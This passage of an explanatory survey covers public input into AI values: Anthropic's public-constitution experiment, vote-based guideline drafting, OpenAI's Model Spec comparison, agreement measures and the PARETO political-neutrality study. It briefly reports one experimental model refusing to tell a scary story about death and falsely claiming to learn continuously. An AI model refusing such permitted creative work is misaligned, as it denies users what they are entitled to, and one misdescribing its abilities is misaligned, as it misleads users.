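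The clearest difference was in social bias. The team tested whether the models relied on stereotypes using BBQ, a benchmark of questions that don't contain enough information to answer. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories, especially disability, which only the public's constitution mentions. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small".

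This is good evidence that a different constitution produces different behaviour. It does not show whether the bridging consensus caused the difference, because the team did not train a third model on statements chosen by simple majority, or at random from the 275. An Anthropic employee might have achieved much the same result by adding a line about disability.

The team also compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans of different political leanings. The model with the public's constitution was two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. People with strong opinions may still want an assistant that has none, so a constitution that comes from the public can make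 a model's answers less like the public's.

Some sample conversations show how the principles affected the models' answers, although two of the researchers chose the prompts after reading both constitutions, hoping to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other said it had no view on controversial claims. The model with the public's constitution refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other told one. Asked if it could learn new things, the model with the public's constitution answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be improving continuously. The other replied, more accurately, that it did not learn from experience. The public's constitution favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", but this kind of training can only teach a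 model to talk as if it learns.

None of these tests measured how closely the model followed each of the 75 principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained with Constitutional AI. The two models were research experiments, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic explained that it had since added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models.

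### Guidelines that the public approved

The 2023 project on medical advice, vaccines and wars ended with a vote on a text, and no one trained a model on it. Its drafting method addresses how to turn many short statements into a usable policy, which the Anthropic team did by hand.

Konya and colleagues first used Remesh to find the answers with the highest approval in their least favourable group. GPT-4 then summarised these answers and drafted 30 to 40 policy clauses. To check that each clause had a basis in what participants wrote, the system found the answer that best supported it and computed

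justification = how strongly the answer supports the clause × the answer's lowest approval in any group

GPT-4 estimated how well an answer supported each clause on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, support for a clause about linking to reputable medical sources was 0.8, and the answer behind it had 60% approval in the group that liked it least. Multiplying the two gave a score of 0.48. The organisers chose 7 to 15 clauses from the ranked list, and experts found through their personal networks then suggested changes. Doctors, for instance, asked for guidance on which medical sources the AI should rely on most, so the organisers added a ranking from medical societies' guidelines down to an individual doctor's opinion. A second group of participants commented on the draft before the final vote.

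Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, including payments to more than 1,500 participants. Support ranged from 75% to 81% for the guidelines as a whole and from 63% to 95% for individual clauses. These figures may be too high, because the participants were more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in general, and enthusiasts were more likely to support the guidelines. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to ten percentage points lower.

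Shaotran and colleagues took part in the same OpenAI programme with Aligned (2023), a platform that selects guidelines for AI models using an algorithm modelled on Community Notes. It also produced a list of approved guidelines but no trained model.

Participants' approval of a text is useful, but it is weak evidence that they would approve of the behaviour it produces. Under one approved clause, the AI should not suggest that a user may be dying, except in an emergency. A model could follow this too rigidly and reassure someone who ought to see a doctor soon. A participant who liked the clause might dislike that answer.

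### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

Even a well-informed person who votes on a rule has to guess what it will do. Suppose two people both want a chatbot to keep suicidal users alive. One votes for a rule that it should immediately give them a crisis line number, and the other votes against it, fearing that users will feel dismissed and leave. They seem to have different values, but they only disagree about what works. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) propose separating the two questions by having the public decide on objectives and experts write the rules they expect to achieve them.

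They also see a weakness in constitutions like the one from the Anthropic project. Its fourth principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Whoever applies this principle has to decide what is good, and in Constitutional AI the grader model applies it.

The team tested its method on mental health, with separate objectives for general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans described the outcomes and values they wanted. GPT-4 condensed the statements with the broadest approval into objectives, which seven mental health experts edited. Another 300 or so people then voted on the edited objectives. The team kept each objective that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group, thresholds that it admits are "somewhat arbitrary". The final sets had between 96% and 98% support overall, and at least 92%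 in every group. An earlier policy on mental health, made with the 2023 process, had 76% support.

The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of the three areas. One objective is that the user avoids impulsive actions, and a matching rule is that the model should not offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as breaking up with a partner. The experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. The average weight was 0.35, so the experts were often divided or expected no effect.

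A language model can now grade any answer by how well it follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. The overall score, called a rule-based reward, is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (grade × weight) / sum of weights

If an answer fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and scores −0.5 on a rule with a weight of 0.2, its reward is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.63. A developer could train a model to earn high rewards, or use the reward to block bad answers before users see them.

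Konya and colleagues compared the rewards given to 65 answers with experts' judgements of how well the answers served the objectives, and found a correlation of 0.84. This is encouraging for such a small sample, but it shows only that the grader agrees with the experts. The public never rated the answers, so we can't tell from this study whether people who approved the objectives would also approve of what the rules reward.

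The near-unanimous support is also less impressive than it looks, because hardly anyone opposes helping a user to understand a diagnosis or feel reassured. The difficulty comes when these two goals conflict, for example because the truth about the diagnosis is frightening, and this system uses the experts' weights to settle such cases. The team considers this a sensible division of labour, and in medicine it is, because experts know much more than the public about what works. On a topic like abortion or immigration, though, the choice of rules would itself be political, and the experts would be deciding much of what the public thought it had decided.

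### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company checked its Model Spec that year against the judgements of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The Model Spec is a long document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Ranking answers instead of rules gave participants concrete behaviour to judge, which Huang and colleagues had recommended after their own project.

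OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about what a model should be willing to say, for instance on politics, on sexual or graphic content, and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret the document differently, and that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on data about human preferences may have influenced its rankings. The figure also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT behaves as participants would like. Because it averages over all participants, it could hide a group that disagreed with the Model Spec on most political prompts. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements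 for future research, so the exercise did not test bridging consensus.

OpenAI derived possible changes to the Model Spec in two ways. A researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading by hand would be impractical with a much larger public. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

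### Whether public input binds a developer

A company can ask the public for advice and remain free to ignore it, or it can commit in advance to adopting the outcome. Beltoft and colleagues want developers to be explicit about which they are offering, though they do not consider the first illegitimate. Anthropic told its participants that it would use their rules to directly instruct its chatbot, but the result was an experimental model.

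As of October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have made a public process binding. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to invest further in exercises like the one in 2025, in which its own staff had the last word. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as the company's own vision of the models' values and behaviour. The blogger thezvi complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not specify who has to approve changes. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the survey doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

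Anthropic did not need the participants' consent to change the principles they had approved. In 2023, participants approved a principle about respecting human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. *In Claude We Trust?*, by the legal scholar Shany (2026), observes that the new 84-page constitution never uses the term "human rights". The constitution still covers some of the same ground, including privacy and equal treatment, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change.

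Some proposals would give the public real power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans should, after three months of training, choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates. Only developers that trained their models on one of the three could get federal contracts.

Beltoft and colleagues focus on publicly funded national models, with Denmark as their example. Under their proposal, citizens could continually suggest changes to a model's constitution, and a deliberative body would decide on them. In their simulations, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held 75% of the deliberative body's seats. This stability depends heavily on the assumption about the seats, and the simulations cannot show whether real citizens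 would accept the result.

Their most useful idea is that when a disagreement persists after deliberation, the constitution should mark the provision as contested and print the minority's version next to the majority's, with equal standing. The Anthropic team dropped the statements about the common good and individual liberty because neither had broad enough support. Under this proposal, both could have stayed, and the developer would have had to decide openly whether the model should present both positions, follow one by default or leave the matter to a human.

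## What should count as agreement when an AI must answer on many issues?

A developer can have its model present both positions on a contested value or follow one by default. To choose, it needs to measure how much agreement each policy would get. The measure it tries to maximise is its agreement objective. Polis's group-informed consensus and Remesh's lowest approval are agreement objectives for a single statement. But a chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects, and a policy that satisfies everyone on one subject may anger half of them on another.

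### Four measures on one question

Group g's approval of response y to question q, written a_g(y, q), can be the share of the group that approves or the group's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are invented approval figures from two groups of equal size for five answers to a question about gun control.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Mean | Lowest | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
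| 1. Refuses to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2. Argues A's case | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3. Leans towards A | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 4. Gives both cases | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 5. Gives both, with more on B's | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Answer 2 has the highest mean approval, answer 3 has the highest product of approvals, and answer 4 has the highest minimum approval. A developer who looked only for equality would choose the refusal, which both groups dislike equally.

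Maximum equal approval rules that out. It first discards any answer that another one beats, meaning at least one group likes the other answer more and neither likes it less. Every other answer in the table beats the refusal. The four that remain form the Pareto frontier, where pleasing one group more always means pleasing the other less. The rule then picks the answer on the frontier with the most nearly equal approval, which is answer 5. Compared with answer 4, this raises group B's approval by 0.02 and lowers group A's by 0.10. When there are only a few answers to choose from, strict equality can therefore lower one group's approval much more than it raises the other's.

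The mean, the product and the minimum belong to one family. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, use it to study how to share out scarce resources. For n groups it is

W_α = [(1/n) × Σ a_g^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the mean. As α approaches 1, it becomes the nth root of the product, which ranks answers in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, it becomes the lowest approval. A higher α gives more priority to the least satisfied group, and when α is above 1, high approval in one group does little to make up for low approval in another. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* describes how to train a single model on several parties' preferences using any of these three measures as the target, so the choice can affect a model's behaviour as well as its test scores.

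*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) gives some evidence about which of these rules people find reasonable. Participants chose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups differently. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum and the second has the larger product. When the two rules favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the product's choice. This isn't conclusive support for the product, because the minimum also picks the $51 proposal, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off. The participants were also dividing up money and waiting times, which are easier to compare across groups than approval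 of a paragraph about guns.

All four measures assume that a rating of 0.6 means the same in both groups. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* explicitly makes this assumption for simplicity. The assumption matters most for maximum equal approval. Suppose group A distrusts AI and rates every answer 0.10 lower. The same answers still have the highest mean, product and minimum, but answer 4 now has the smallest gap on the frontier, and group A benefits because it prefers answer 4 to answer 5.

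### Averaging over many questions

To judge a model on many questions, a developer needs an issue distribution, a list of questions with weights w_q that add up to 1. The model's answer to question q is y_q. There are two ways to extend the lowest-approval rule to many questions.

lowest group average = min over groups of Σ w_q × a_g(y_q, q)

average lowest approval = Σ w_q × min over groups of a_g(y_q, q)

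Suppose a model takes group A's side on one issue and group B's side on another, and the two issues have equal weight. Group A's approval is 0.9 on the first issue and 0.3 on the second, and group B's is the reverse. Each group's approval averages 0.6 across the two issues, so the lowest group average is 0.6. But the less satisfied group's approval is 0.3 on each issue, so averaging the lowest approval on each issue gives 0.3.

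The same choice of order arises in other fields. Dütting and colleagues distinguish a policy that is fair on average from one that is fair each time, and *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws the same distinction for deciding where to put a public facility. The order makes no difference to the plain mean. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved more generally that a rule must be utilitarian if it never selects an outcome when another would make everyone better off, and if it satisfies a linearity condition that amounts to indifference about whether we assess welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. Anyone who wants to give priority to the less satisfied group therefore has to choose an order.

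For a chatbot, it seems better to take the lowest group approval on each issue before averaging across issues. A member of group B who asks only about the first issue gets an answer their group dislikes, and answers they would have liked on other issues don't help them. The best argument for averaging first is that people sometimes gain from trades. If group A cares much more about the first issue and group B about the second, both might prefer a model that favors each group on the issue it cares about more. But approval ratings don't record how much people care, so a developer can't use them to tell a good trade from two unfair answers.

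Averaging first also requires the same groups on every issue. If issue 1 divides the public by religion and issue 2 divides it by income, there is no "group A" whose approval we can average across both. Taking the lowest group approval on each issue first avoids this problem, because the groups can differ between issues.

### Who chooses the weights

Weights can reverse a ranking even after the developer has settled on an order. Suppose we score each policy by its lowest approval on each issue. Policy P, which does very well on an easy issue and badly on a hard one, can then rank above or below policy Q, which is more even, depending on how much weight each issue gets.

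| | Easy issue | Hard issue | Equal weights | 80% on the easy issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.80 |
| Policy Q | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Q wins with equal weights, and P wins once the easy issue has more than two thirds of the weight. Whoever sets the weights can therefore choose the winner without changing anyone's ratings.

The organisers of a study can set the weight of each issue, but even equal weights depend on how they divide up the subject. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that splitting one viewpoint into two can increase its influence without any change in what people think. Similarly, if every entry on a list of issues has equal weight, a list with separate entries for deportation and birthright citizenship but only one for abortion gives immigration twice the weight of abortion.

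Participants could set the weights instead, for example by dividing 100 points among the issues. This would measure what the public considers important, but a majority could give almost no weight to an issue that matters a lot to a small group, such as how a model talks about a particular disability.

A third option is to weight each issue by how often users ask about it. The score then reflects the answers people get, but it can hide a serious failure on a rarely asked question. Users also differ from the public. If people stop asking about a subject because they expect a hostile answer, its weight falls and the model's score rises.

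Wu and Bodhwani conclude that no averaging rule is always correct and that the rule should match the claim being made. Query weights suit the claim that users usually get answers both sides accept, but not the claim that a model treats both sides fairly on every major issue. To support the second claim, a developer should publish the lowest approval on each issue, so that readers can see policy P's 0.20 whatever the issue's weight.

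### Maximum equal approval as a definition of neutrality

Research on political neutrality provides the fullest test of an agreement objective across issues. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because an opinion halfway between left and right is still a political opinion. The brief recommends approximations.

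Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes one candidate, maximum equal approval, in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Stray prefers Wikipedia's approach to neutrality, under which the parties to a dispute need only agree that an article presents their views fairly. Maximum equal approval turns this into a quantity that a survey can measure. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI is one that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train such a model, but it would have to withhold good arguments from users because they might be persuaded.

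Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the formal version. For a prompt x, let s_1 and s_2 be the two sides' approval of a response, and let P(x) be the Pareto frontier of all possible responses. The neutral response is

y* = the response in P(x) that minimises f(s_1, s_2)

where f measures imbalance. It can be the difference between the two scores, the logarithm of their ratio (ignoring its sign), or the lower score with a minus sign in front, which makes the rule pick the highest minimum. If the frontier is continuous and includes some responses that each side likes better than the other does, it crosses the line s_1 = s_2 at exactly one point, and all three versions of f select that point. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous because one can always reword a response slightly. The conflict between answers 4 and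 5 in the gun control example would then disappear, because some wording between them would please both groups equally. A study can test only a limited number of responses, though, so the best one it finds may not be the true maximum.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American policy issues, including abortion, deportation, the minimum wage and transgender athletes. For each issue, they searched past opinion polls for a question that captured the main disagreement and used it to define two sides. For gun control, participants chose between stricter measures and protecting broad Second Amendment rights.

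The team took prompts from Reddit posts and lightly edited them, to reflect how people really ask about politics. Each issue had ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One neutral prompt was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" A charged one was a question about why affirmative action isn't racist. For each of the 200 prompts, the team generated eight responses of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs.

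The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one AI response on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each response, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". These 29,736 readings produced 208,152 ratings, which make up the PARETO dataset.

The table gives average approval on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The team labelled one side of each issue conservative and the other liberal to combine the results. "Lower side" is the approval of whichever side liked the response less on each issue, averaged over the 20 issues.

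| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower side | Issues on the frontier | Issues with maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 50% | 0% |
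| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 85% | 60% |

The balanced response had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, whichever version of f the team used. People rated it only about 0.06 lower than a response that argued for their own side. On every issue, at least one type of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best responses scored about 0.70 on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but lower on abortion and healthcare.

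These results are encouraging, but a score of 0.68 means an average rating slightly below "agree", not 68% approval. Averaged over all seven statements, 42% of the ratings of balanced responses were clearly favourable (at least 0.75), compared with 37% for the defaults. The balanced responses are better described as widely tolerated than widely loved. Only 4% of their ratings were clearly unfavourable, compared with 14% for the one-sided responses.

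Approval also fell sharply on some issues. Conservatives approved of the balanced response on abortion 26% less than the one that argued their side, and liberals approved of the balanced response on police funding 14% less. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant responded to the balanced answer on school vouchers by saying there were not two sides, because voucher supporters were simply wrong.

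Four of the five default responses did better with liberals than with conservatives, by between 0.06 and 0.12. The fifth, Grok's, had a gap of only 0.01, partly because it leaned in different directions on different issues. It did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Averaging each group's approval across issues and then taking the lowest gives Grok 0.60, while taking the lowest approval on each issue and then averaging gives 0.56. Chance variation in the ratings would produce some difference for any response, but the balanced response, which had about as many readings, fell by only 0.01. Here, comparing the two calculations distinguishes a model that is balanced on each issue from one whose biases partly cancel out.

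Charged prompts lowered approval significantly, especially of the default responses. Stray and colleagues conclude that models handle such questions worse. Hostile questions may instead have put readers in a bad mood, leading them to rate the answers lower.

Averaging is also a problem across prompts. Maximum equal approval is defined for one prompt at a time, but the team reported each issue's average score over its ten prompts. With only about 19 readings per response, it had little choice. If a model slanted its answers towards supporters of a policy when the question favoured the policy, and towards opponents when it didn't, it could look balanced on the issue while giving every user a slanted answer. The balanced response probably didn't do this, because its instructions required equal space for each side. A developer who used issue-level scores to train a model would need to guard against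 this kind of slant.

### Issue sides and the liberal-conservative axis

Most earlier tests of political bias assumed that the two sides are always liberals and conservatives. The PARETO team checked this assumption by applying principal components analysis, the method Polis uses for its map, to the positions participants stated on each issue. The first axis matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, but positions on several issues did not line up with it. Those on labour unions and the death penalty were closer to perpendicular than parallel to the axis. The second axis captured almost as much variation as the first.

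Most participants took the liberal side on at least one of their four issues and the conservative side on at least one other. A test that sorted people by party would have assigned many of them the wrong position on an issue they had been asked about directly.

The liberal-conservative axis still matters. After the team labelled each position liberal or conservative, every pair of issues was positively correlated, so someone with a liberal position on one was more likely to have a liberal position on any other. The axis may also appear weak partly because of missing data. Each participant answered only four of the 20 questions, so 80% of the possible answers were missing, and the apparent strength of an axis depends on how the analysis treats those gaps. The case for defining sides issue by issue does not depend on the exact figures, however. Asking people whether they support the death penalty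 is the most direct way to identify its supporters and opponents, and so to check whether both groups accept an answer about it.

### Approving of an answer and agreeing on a value

Someone who opposes school vouchers can approve of an answer that gives both sides' arguments without opposing vouchers any less. PARETO therefore found wide acceptance of a way to present disagreements rather than agreement about vouchers, and Stray and colleagues don't suggest otherwise.

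The results support a rule that a chatbot should present both cases when asked about a contested policy, but they give developers much less guidance for AI systems that have to act. For example, software that ranks job applicants either gives weight to affirmative action or doesn't, and it can't satisfy both sides by presenting both cases.

The survey's wording also matters. In 2025, Stray proposed asking whether an answer fairly includes your view, and stressed that this is different from asking whether it is the answer you want. The main results in 2026 use "I approve of this AI response", which people can easily read as the second question. Stray and colleagues reply that all seven statements correlate and give similar frontiers, so they appear to measure a single underlying attitude. But correlated ratings can still have different levels. When the response changed from one that argued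 the participant's own case to the balanced one, agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2% on average, while approval fell by about 8%, so some people evidently found the balanced answer fair but still liked it less.

Approval also correlated with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. Stray and colleagues take this to suggest that a balanced model could be commercially viable. But the study did not let participants choose between a balanced model and one that agreed with them, and one-sided responses got higher approval from the side they favored.

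### Equality between unequal or mistaken sides

Maximum equal approval gives each side the same weight, even if one is nine times as large as the other. Stray and colleagues defend this with a thought experiment from Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who could end up on either side would have reason to want both treated alike. They accept that some situations may call for a different balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size.

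Unequal power between groups is a harder problem than unequal size. A well-known criticism of formal equality holds that treating an oppressed group and its oppressors alike just preserves the existing arrangement. Stray and colleagues give three replies. First, minorities often have less power, and equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. Second, favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other to a different source of information. Third, the two sides often disagree about which of them has more power.

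The second reply is the strongest because it rests on the purpose of neutrality, which, on this view, is to keep people who disagree using a source they all trust. The first reply works only when the smaller side is also the weaker one. In a dispute between a few large employers and their workers, for example, equal approval would add to the influence of the employers, who already have more.

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They argue that most real controversies involve both, and that people will give lower ratings to answers that mislead them, which should push models towards accuracy. This is plausible when only one side believes something false, but it fails when both sides share the error, because then nobody objects. Stray and colleagues leave testing whether the rule favours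 true claims to future research.

They also argue that once a bad idea has enough supporters to cause a public controversy, suppressing it is likely to do more harm than answering it, except in cases such as incitement to imminent violence. In the 2025 essay, Stray bases this on respect for the people who hold an opinion, whatever its merits. He would usually leave flat-earth arguments out of an answer about the shape of the Earth, but include them if the user believed them or an important policy depended on the question.

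As that example shows, the answer depends heavily on who counts as a side. Stray calls deciding this perhaps the most challenging part of the principle, and warns that someone could exploit it by making a fringe position look more popular than it is. Stray and colleagues suggest a cutoff based on group size. If an answer has room for k positions, it should include the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With room for three, a position held by a third of the public would be guaranteed a place, but one held by a tenth might be left out.

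## How few votes are enough to find a consensus?

All of these agreement objectives require the developer to know how much each group approves of each answer or statement. The PARETO team recruited thousands of people to rate a fixed set of responses, but on a deliberation platform, participants keep adding statements and most of the possible votes are never cast. In the UberX consultation in Taiwan, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022).

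### The cost of asking about everything

Suppose a consultation has 1,000 statements and two opinion groups. The developer wants to know each group's approval of each statement to within five percentage points, and wants to be 95% confident that all 2,000 estimates are that close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often an estimate from n randomly chosen voters will be off by ε or more:

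chance of a miss ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of the 2,000 estimates misses is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. It is therefore enough to allow each one 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. Solving for n gives

n = ln(2 / 0.000025) / (2 × 0.05²) = 11.29 / 0.005 ≈ 2,258

That makes 2,258 votes per statement per group, or about 4.5 million in all. If 1,000 people cast 50 votes each, the developer has 50,000. If those votes are spread evenly across the statements and two equal groups, each statement gets 25 votes per group, and the margin of error on each estimate is about 20 points either way.

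The inequality gives a sufficient number of votes, but fewer may be enough. A less cautious calculation, using the normal approximation, gives about 1,800. The number of votes needed depends mostly on the precision, not on the number of statements. A single estimate would still need 738 votes, whereas accepting an error of ten points instead of five reduces the requirement from 2,258 votes to 565.

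These figures are for learning about a large public from a random sample. If the developer only wants to know what the 1,000 participants think, it can have all of them vote on everything, but that takes a million votes, which is still 20 times the budget.

Finding a consensus doesn't require an accurate approval figure for every statement, because an unpopular statement can be ruled out whether its approval is 12% or 17%.

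### Dropping weak statements early

With adaptive routing, a platform uses the votes it already has to decide which statements to show next. Polis does this by favouring statements that have attracted agreement. Remesh instead chooses which votes to ask for uniformly at random, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023).

Successive halving is a simple adaptive method. In the first round, each of the 1,000 participants votes on ten statements, so each statement gets about five votes from each group. The software ranks the statements by their approval in the less favourable group and drops the bottom half. Suppose a statement turns out to need at least three agree votes from each group to survive. A statement that 80% of both groups support has an 89% chance of surviving. One with 90% support in group A and 30% in group B has a 16% chance.

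The second round divides another 10,000 votes among half as many statements, so each statement gets twice as many votes. After three rounds, 125 statements are left, and the developer can ask everyone to vote on the best 20.

| Round | Statements | Votes per statement from each group | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Final | 20 | 500 | 20,000 |

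This uses the same 50,000 votes, but the developer now knows exactly how many participants in each group approve of each finalist. If the participants are a random sample of the public, the figures are accurate to within about nine points for the public. The final vote matters because some statements will survive the early rounds by luck, with scores that are too high.

Using fewer votes risks losing unusual ideas. The first round drops about one in nine statements with 80% support in both groups. This hardly matters if several people submitted similar statements, but an idea that only one person thought of could disappear after ten votes. Early voters also influence what later voters see, so an organised group that arrives first could eliminate a statement before most people have read it. The method also requires each person's group to be known from the start, which is easy with Remesh's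 named groups but much harder in Polis, where the groups are derived from the votes.

### What adaptive routing can guarantee

Halpern and colleagues study the harder task of choosing a shortlist of k statements that represents the participants as a whole. They use a standard called justified representation, which requires that in any group of at least 1/k of the voters who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves a statement on the shortlist.

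A small example shows why this takes so many votes. Half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3, so all three have 50% approval. A fair shortlist of two has to include statement 1, but the platform can't identify it from approval rates alone. It has to ask the same people about at least two of the three statements and see whether they approve both. With 1,000 statements there are 499,500 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which pairs matter. If 1,000 people each vote on 50 statements at random, only two or three people, on average, vote on both statements in a given pair. For roughly eight in nine sets of three statements, no one votes on all three.

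Halpern and colleagues prove that this makes non-adaptive methods, which fix all their questions before the first vote, impractical. For some shortlist lengths, the number of questions has to grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of questions by about 2,000. The bound holds even if each question reveals how the entire population would vote on the statements in it.

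Their adaptive algorithm starts with an arbitrary shortlist and asks new participants about those statements and some others. It then swaps in the statement that most increases voters' satisfaction, giving less weight to voters who already approve of several statements on the list. The number of participants it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

This is a large improvement, but the guarantee still requires too many participants to be practical. To choose a shortlist of five from 1,000 statements, with 50 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8.4 billion participants, roughly the population of the Earth. A weaker guarantee, which protects only groups twice as large, requires about 25 million. The formula allows for the worst possible pattern of opinions, and real opinions are easier to handle.

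Halpern and colleagues simulated their algorithms on 13 Polis conversations, each with between 87 and 1,000 voters, using 20 votes per voter. An improved version, which reuses old votes and collects more votes on promising statements, met the standard in 83% of cases and came reasonably close in the rest. Choosing the statements with the highest overall approval failed to meet it in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

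So 20 votes per person can be enough in practice, with two reservations. The real conversations had too many missing votes for a simulation, so the team filled them in by matrix factorisation, and the resulting votes may be tidier than real ones. The team also removed every statement that more than 60% of participants approved, because such statements make representation too easy. Those are the statements a developer looking for a bridging consensus most wants to find. The results are therefore better evidence about representing a divided public than about finding what it agrees on.

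*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler goal, a shortlist that includes at least one statement approved by each of as many participants as possible. To come close to the best achievable guarantee, an adaptive method needs a number of votes proportional to the number of statements, while a non-adaptive method needs a number proportional to the square of the number of statements. In Polis conversations, the number of statements tends to be within a constant factor of the number of participants, so a non-adaptive method is no better than asking every participant about every statement.

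Even with routing, a statement that arrives late may never get enough votes, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. Grossi lists choosing what to ask each participant next as an open problem in the field, because nobody has settled what "best supports" a deliberation.

### Filling in the missing votes

Remesh asks for a random subset of the votes and predicts the rest, a method that *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* calls elicitation inference. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes dialogues that Remesh hosted among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The percentages it reports for each group's agreement combine real votes with predicted ones.

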